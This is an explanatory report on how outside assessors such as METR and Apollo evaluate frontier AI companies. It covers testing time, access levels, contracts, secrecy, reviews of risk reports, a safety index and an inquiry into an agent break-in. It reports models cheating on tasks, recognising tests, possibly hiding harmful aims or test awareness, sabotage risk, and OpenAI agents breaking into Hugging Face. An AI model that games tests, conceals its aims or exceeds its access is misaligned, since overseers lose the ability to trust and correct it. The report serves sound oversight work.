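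METR says the evaluation took two weeks, but almost all the results in its report date from after the warning about the bug. That warning came only two days before the preliminary report and a week before publication.

The questions covered things that a test can't reveal, such as how the company trained the model. METR had introduced such a list for GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that OpenAI's answers had made METR more confident in its results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also used confidential information from OpenAI to support its estimate of how capable the company's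 models might become over the next six months, so readers can't see all the evidence for that estimate.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding with them that they would check for confidential material and not interfere with its conclusions about risk. It said it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response to their review. But it also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The public should therefore not treat the test as formal oversight.

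A developer usually also summarises outside tests in its *system card*, the safety report it publishes with a new model. These summaries can be very short. In the overview of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said in one sentence that METR's work was consistent with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. Readers can learn which of the company's statements the assessor had to take on trust only if the assessor publishes a separate report.

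### How long assessors get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects published figures on how long testers had access to models before release. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only part of it, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

| Model | Released | Assessor | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
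| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

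Many developers don't publish access times, so the table may not be representative. Every test in it was shorter than 20 business days, the length given as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, also states that testing a substantially new system often takes at least that long.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that assessors given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They can run tests they already have, but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer assessment could delay the model's release, and the company has to assign staff to supervise it. The model may also change so much during that time that the results no longer apply to the version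 released to the public.

Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo had even less time for testing than these dates suggest. Declining was better than giving a verdict on thin evidence, but it did not stop the release. Anthropic still included a section called "External testing from Apollo Research" in the model's system card, so anyone who read only the table of contents could have thought that Apollo had assessed the model.

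### What each level of access can show

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

Access Level 1 (AL1) gives the assessor *black-box* access, which means the assessor can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot see the calculations inside. The assessor can also read the model's reasoning, switch off safety filters and use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The company gives the assessor at least 20 business days and basic information about the training data and safeguards. With AL1, an assessor can show that a model can do something dangerous or that a safeguard fails, but not that the model lacks an ability, because a different request might have brought it out.

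At Access Level 2 (AL2), or *grey-box* access, the assessor can train the model further on the assessor's own data and see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The assessor also sees how the company's safety filters respond and gets a detailed description of the company's own tests. This access lets the assessor measure the model's abilities more precisely with fewer attempts, and extra training on harmful material gives a more reliable estimate of the most that a misuser could get from the model. But the assessor sees at most a limited part of the model's internal calculations, so it could still miss a hidden behaviour that none of its tests trigger.

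Access Level 3 (AL3) is *white-box* access. The assessor can examine and alter all the model's internal calculations, see a detailed breakdown of the training data and read the company's full test reports. The assessor can then look for internal signs that the model is lying or deliberately doing badly on tests, and check whether the company's evidence supports its claims. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results, but the evidence for that comes from open models, and they found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed one. Methods for interpreting a model's internals are still unreliable, so even this level couldn't prove that a model is safe.

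By these definitions, the recent tests by METR and Apollo used black-box access to the model, with some useful additions. Reasoning traces are among the most valuable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52 per cent of these cases its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in a test. It showed none in the comparison cases. Apollo would have missed this if it had seen only the scores, which were reassuring.

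METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that even fairly generous access may not produce a reliable measurement. METR (2026) had the final version, the model's reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It tried to measure how long tasks could be, in human working time, before the model failed half of them. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number reliable. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

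METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by the model, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a finding by Apollo that might complicate this. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognised tests less often, or it may only have mentioned them less often. METR warned that a future model could appear to behave better because it had learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out.

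Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues had already argued for deeper access in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Assessors have since gained more than black-box access, and OpenAI has shared reasoning traces with METR and Apollo since GPT-5. But the paper's main technical argument still applies. Nobody can try every possible request, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper on access levels, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

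### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts use different names for the parties, which suggests that they come from more than one contract. An individual assessor may therefore not have agreed to all the published terms.

The contract's definition of confidential information is very broad. It includes what the assessor learns about OpenAI's products, research and business, the assessor's work under the contract, the contract's terms, and unreleased models and everything they produce. An assessor may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but it must first submit the text and get written approval.

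OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts is reasonable, since an outsider can easily misunderstand how a company set up a model. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to these two grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its decision. METR had only an informal understanding that the review would not affect its conclusions. A clause listing the permitted grounds for objection and setting a time limit would protect assessors much better, with little risk to OpenAI's secrets.

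If an assessor finds, a week before release, that a model gives serious help with cyberattacks, it can tell OpenAI. Without permission, it can't tell the public, a journalist or another developer, or even confirm that the model exists. After the release, the assessor could open an ordinary account and test the public version again. But the contract treats each version of a model separately, and OpenAI doesn't release the helpful-only version, so results from that version would stay confidential, as would results from early checkpoints and models the company keeps for its own use. The assessor also couldn't quote the contract to explain its silence.

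In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. By then most findings about a model would be of little use. Assessors may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to keep the disclosure narrow. This should protect an assessor that receives a subpoena, but it doesn't appear to cover one that wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative.

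The redactions disclosed so far have been modest. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public report on GPT-5 left out: details of the list of questions for OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. There is no sign in METR's reports that OpenAI has blocked a finding, but an assessor under these terms would find it hard to complain in public, so the absence of complaints is only weak evidence that nothing was blocked.

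### Why METR didn't call its early work an audit

METR said in a 2024 statement that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits, because the team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal agreement that its results would affect the decision to release the models.

The team's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let it train them further, and never gave it the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the final model could handle longer texts and solve some problems better, which addressed some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. A reliable judgement would have required new experiments on the released model.

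By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's reasoning and answers to detailed questions. Technical access had improved much more than the legal position, which had hardly changed. OpenAI still had to approve the report, and METR still told readers not to rely on it as formal oversight. In 2024 METR had said that evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. But in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, it welcomed the chance to try out methods without the "friction" of a formal oversight relationship.

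### Keeping companies' secrets

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor with grey-box access may work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to words. Testing safety filters also produces a list of their weaknesses, which would help an attacker. An assessor with several clients might unintentionally pass ideas from one developer to a rival. A malicious assessor could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack.

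Many of these risks have practical remedies. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let the assessor query it remotely, through accounts that expire and a system that logs every action. It can show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues think such measures already make AL2 feasible, though developers would need experienced staff to run them.

METR said in February 2026 that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which only the people on a particular project may see. The levels also apply to information about METR's funding, policy work and relationships with companies. Labels on documents and chat channels show staff the level, and METR's software prevents them from sharing a document outside the organisation unless someone has marked it for external sharing.

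METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means, and they call the company that made it the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can run it or read its answers, and they work with a private copy of METR's testing software. METR also checks new employees' backgrounds and has them practise protecting secrets under mock questioning.

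Information can also leak in less obvious ways, such as through a calendar entry on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" is a risk, because if METR then declines to answer about a different model, people could infer that it has access to that one. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them. It tests and audits its computer security at least once a year, gets regular advice from outside experts, and has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of security controls at one point in time but not how well they work over a longer period.

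These rules also limit what METR's experts can say publicly. Staff may comment on a company only from public information. Outside official communications, METR asks them not to make claims such as that no company is close to having a certain ability, because listeners could assume the claim comes from inside knowledge. As a result, people who have seen the newest models are often less free than others to say how advanced AI has become.

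### What companies want from outside tests

Developers see outside testing as an addition to their own work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, says that outside assessors can check a company's tests and reasoning, apply their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. The report also allows company staff to apply their own methods, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. That may be good internal practice, but outsiders expect more independence from a third party.

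Reviewing a company's safety tests can be cheaper than repeating them. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker might achieve. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed some procedures in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review was a good use of outsiders, though they depended on evidence that OpenAI had produced.

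The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to show first that they can protect it. The security requirement is hard to dispute, and METR's precautions are an attempt to meet it. The limit on information is more of a problem, because outsiders often can't know which documents matter until they have seen them. If the company decides what is necessary, it may leave out evidence that would have raised a new question. The Forum also says, correctly, that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, but new groups can gain experience only if companies give them access.

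In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI focuses on the quality of the tests. It wants every report to state exactly what claim the test supports and how the evaluators set up the model. That setup includes the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to retry failed steps. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, so OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. It also asks them to report whether the model cheated, refused tasks, had seen the answers before or deliberately underperformed.

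These are sensible demands, and METR's work supports them. Human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 had cheated on some tasks, which cut METR's estimate of the task length it could manage from about 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI also cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which ten times as much computing improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the score was still rising at the highest amount. A low score may therefore reflect the shortness of the test more than the model's ability. OpenAI recommends that assessors report the computing, time and number of attempts they allowed the model, but the playbook doesn't guarantee assessors a minimum period of access.

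### Testing without permission

Some assessors avoid these restrictions by testing models without the developer's involvement. METR publishes a list of 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which came from partnerships with companies. The other three, all from 2025, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family. These are open models, so METR didn't need an account to test them or anyone's approval to publish.

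Closed models are harder to test this way, because researchers have to use an ordinary account and accept the company's terms. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety testers may need to do. The company can close the account or, in principle, sue. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that the generator could reproduce images from well-known films. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. But a test for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

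*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who test companies' models. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. For the legal protection, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical protection would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, and give anyone they suspend a way to appeal.

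A researcher trying to break a safeguard looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. Approval in advance would help companies tell them apart, but it could exclude independent researchers without the right connections. A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, so it can't stop a prosecutor from taking legal action, or a film studio that objects to someone generating copies of its characters. Only legislation could give researchers more complete protection.

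A safe harbour would let researchers publish without the company's approval, but it would not let them see anything that ordinary customers can't. Charnock and colleagues note that safety filters on the public version can hide a model's capabilities, and that limits on use may prevent researchers from running enough tests for a statistically reliable result. Researchers would also find any danger only after the company had released the model.

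## Reviewing companies' safety policies and risk reports

A nonprofit can also assess a developer without testing its models. It can read the developer's safety rules and judge whether they are clear, or read the developer's argument that a model is safe and judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

### How safety policies spread and changed

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, described the idea of a responsible scaling policy in a post on 26 September 2023. A developer would set limits in advance and test regularly for early signs that a model was approaching them. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was following its policy, and to have a chance to criticise changes to it. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier.

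OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under these voluntary commitments, they would also state what level of risk would be intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level.

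METR's December 2025 comparison covered the policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the policies name biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as dangers to test for, and describe how the company would protect a dangerous model from theft and misuse. METR described what the policies have in common but did not grade them. A company whose policy has all the usual elements can still be the only judge of whether its model has reached a threshold.

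A company can also rewrite its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and it removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it no longer promises to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards and has no significant lead over its competitors.

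Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, included this change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules for models it uses only internally. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

The pledge to stop at a stated limit was one of the easiest parts of a policy for outsiders to check, but there is a reasonable case for dropping it. If one company stops and its rivals don't, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models. Thresholds have also been hard to measure, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests.

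Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company aims to be candid about the overall danger, even where its own models add little to the danger already posed by competitors' models. Anthropic says it will "work towards a practice of" getting outside reviews of these reports, but this doesn't oblige it to get one. The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company redacts and reviews the reports.

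### Advice on OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI let METR and other outsiders comment on a safety argument while it was still collecting the evidence. In 2025 it asked them about its plan to train a deliberately dangerous version of its open model gpt-oss. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. The reviewers first saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had trained in the same way, and then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice.

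OpenAI limited what reviewers could recommend. Each suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, and it had to add a test or help bring out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 working days, using data it could obtain. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model, or what a group with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker could do with it.

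METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine in the safety document it published with gpt-oss. METR left out one urgent recommendation that it considered only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

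In that recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to state what results would put a model in its "High" category of dangerous ability. An earlier model, o3, had already beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, so the result on the fourth, ProtocolQA, could influence the classification more than any other. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. As METR had asked, OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated scores on ProtocolQA and trained gpt-oss on similar material. But it described its decision about the category only as a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them.

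OpenAI also asked METR to delete a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the deletion and said its conclusions hadn't changed. However, the comparison was in the passage about thresholds, so readers lost some evidence on the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met.

METR considered the other five urgent recommendations implemented. METR might have had less effect if OpenAI had asked for comments on a finished report, because changing an experiment would then have meant repeating it. OpenAI hopes to use this kind of review again where outsiders lack the equipment to run a test themselves.

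### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out its evidence. For each claim in the argument, METR usually considers whether Anthropic has given enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. It calls objections critical if they would probably change the report's main conclusion, significant if they create real doubt about a claim, and minor otherwise. METR raised no critical objections in the first three reviews.

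#### The pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would lead to a later catastrophe. Examples of such acts include planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about whether Anthropic would notice if a model had harmful aims. Anthropic relied partly on the models' inability to hide their reasoning during complex tasks, but METR thought a model might conceal such aims by habit, without needing to write about them.

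Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a critical review by Anthropic's own staff, and let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of Opus 4. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. This mattered because a model trained that way might learn to hide such thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had applied only negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

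METR had less success in checking the answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into one model than another. A company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so, since most of the private evidence came from the company.

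Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. The fixes improved the report, but the public saw only the remaining objections. For each of the next two reviews, METR published one version about the report it had first received and another about the revised report. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first version.

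#### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also makes two major objections, that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could have hidden harmful aims from the company's assessment, but METR was uncertain. Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones, but both major objections remained.

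Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10 per cent coverage to nearly 100 per cent.

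METR's criticism was sharper in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. The model scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three employees thought this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't.

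The wording was also a problem. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at almost zero. The title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which might have encouraged reassuring answers. METR saw no sign that the follow-up messages had strongly pressured anyone, but it had read only summaries of them.

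METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR began this review in March, when the model was already public. A reviewer advising Anthropic before the release would not have had the evidence from public use.

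#### The August 2026 report

METR worked under different terms for its two reviews in the autumn.

| Published | Subject | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, one interview | Checked it before publication and made no changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
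| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Supplementary document and answers to questions | Could veto it; no redactions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

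The October review was about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They began before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and did not have the wider access that Anthropic promised. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

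The November review came out of a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because a company is supposed to take more care once its models cross such a threshold. It also shows why reviewers should judge risk and thresholds separately, since a company can be right that a disaster is unlikely for now and still fail to notice that its models have crossed a threshold.

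METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers then know that something is missing, but they can't check the findings that depend on it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the longer assessment, along with some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

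METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk in the pilot, in both reviews of Opus 4.6, and in November. This could mean METR was lenient, but the models may instead have been too weak to cause a catastrophe. The reviews are more useful for showing where Anthropic's arguments were poor than for settling which explanation is right.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR wrote a risk assessment itself instead of commenting on a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the companies' internal use of AI agents over the month to 16 March, whether or not they planned to release the models.

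METR had argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. An assessment at release can come too late, because employees may already have been using the model for months and giving it access to the company's code and computers. METR therefore considers regular assessments of a company more promising than assessments of each new model at release.

METR could read the raw reasoning of four companies' internal models, and the companies told it how they monitored the models and how quickly AI was progressing. METR sent each company a private report. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four. The public report's main conclusion was that a small rogue deployment was plausible, but not one that would be very hard to stop.

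None of the companies in the pilot had the right to approve the public text. A company could withhold a fact, but it could not block a conclusion that METR could support without that fact. METR sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. By contrast, METR's reports on OpenAI's unreleased models need OpenAI's approval.

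The companies still had a lot of control over the project. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason and without public notice. METR offered this option to protect its relationships with the companies, and the option may have helped persuade four competitors to join a project with no established rules. But a company would have had the strongest reason to leave after reading an alarming private report. If one had done so, readers would not have known, and the findings about the remaining companies could have made the industry look safer than it was.

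METR also let companies remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note. METR admitted that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

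For the same reason, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Most careful writers would cut such a claim, but METR did not say whether it applied the same test to flattering claims. A report that drops only weak criticisms will make the companies look somewhat better than the evidence warrants.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This made it easier for competitors to take part, since none had to fear being ranked last. But a customer or legislator who read that monitoring systems varied in quality couldn't tell which company had the worst one. Each company received its own results in a private report, so those with weak safeguards could improve them, but they faced little public pressure to do so.

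METR disclosed these compromises and stood by its conclusions. It wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public. It would help if the assessor named any company that withdrew after receiving its private report, and marked every redaction even when it couldn't describe what was missing. Companies might refuse these terms, and METR can't force them to accept.

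METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October. This appears to be the 11-week study of Anthropic that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. If so, it went deeper than the pilot but covered only one company.

### The AI Safety Index

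The Future of Life Institute compares companies without needing their consent. Its AI Safety Index gives each developer letter grades. The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports, published test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The overall grade is the average of those six grades.

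| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |

No company did better than a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

An index like this can include companies that would never give METR access, and its graders have no access to lose by giving a bad grade. But public documents are better evidence of how much a company discloses than of how careful it is. A company with good unpublished safeguards can get a worse grade than one with weaker safeguards and a detailed website. Google DeepMind has objected that such ratings don't account for all its safety work. Outsiders can't judge that complaint unless the company publishes more about the work.

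The questionnaire could fill some of the gaps, but the institute has to rely on the companies' answers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had commissioned independent tests of a model's dangerous abilities before release. xAI answered no. Zhipu AI answered yes, but said it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name, which doesn't show that any test had taken place. Zhipu also reported that testers could have more than three weeks with the model, send it unlimited requests and, in some cases, publish without approval.

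OpenAI's answers sounded less generous. It reported giving testers more than two weeks with its model o3, limiting how many requests they could send, and requiring its approval to publish pre-release results. But it named the testers, including METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. METR's own account of testing o3 for three weeks is consistent with OpenAI's answer, whereas nobody outside Zhipu can check its claims without knowing whom to ask. A panel that only counted favourable answers would reward Zhipu for claims the panel couldn't verify.

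The overall grade also depends on how the panel combines the six areas. Averaging them lets a company make up for a poor plan to control dangerous systems by publishing more information or causing less harm today. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe would weight the areas differently from someone worried about present harms. The letter grades also don't correspond to fixed levels of risk, so a reader can't infer from a C+ how likely an accident is.

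The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. It uses outside graders to assess companies, which reduces its influence over the results, but it still chooses the graders and decides what evidence to collect for them. Critics can look up much of that evidence, which is harder with a METR review based on confidential documents.

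Grades can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic tied for the top grade in December 2025, less than three months before it dropped its pledge to pause.

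## Investigations and assessments inside companies

METR's reviews of risk reports depended mostly on documents and answers that a company chose to supply. In 2026, a few outside researchers also worked on companies' premises, where they could question staff and search records that the companies would not share externally. Early that year, METR sent someone to test Anthropic's monitoring software. In July and August, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system. This kind of work received wide public attention only after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

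### The Hugging Face inquiry

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the break-in, METR proposed that companies log incidents in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. It also proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The next day, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, but on narrower terms.

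The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked under a contract with METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Press accounts described them differently but correctly. CNBC (2026) referred to two METR employees and a contractor, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* referred to three researchers from METR and Redwood Research.

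The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. They had originally agreed on two, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August. They could read the agents' logs only in the offices, and Cotra said they stayed until ten each night.

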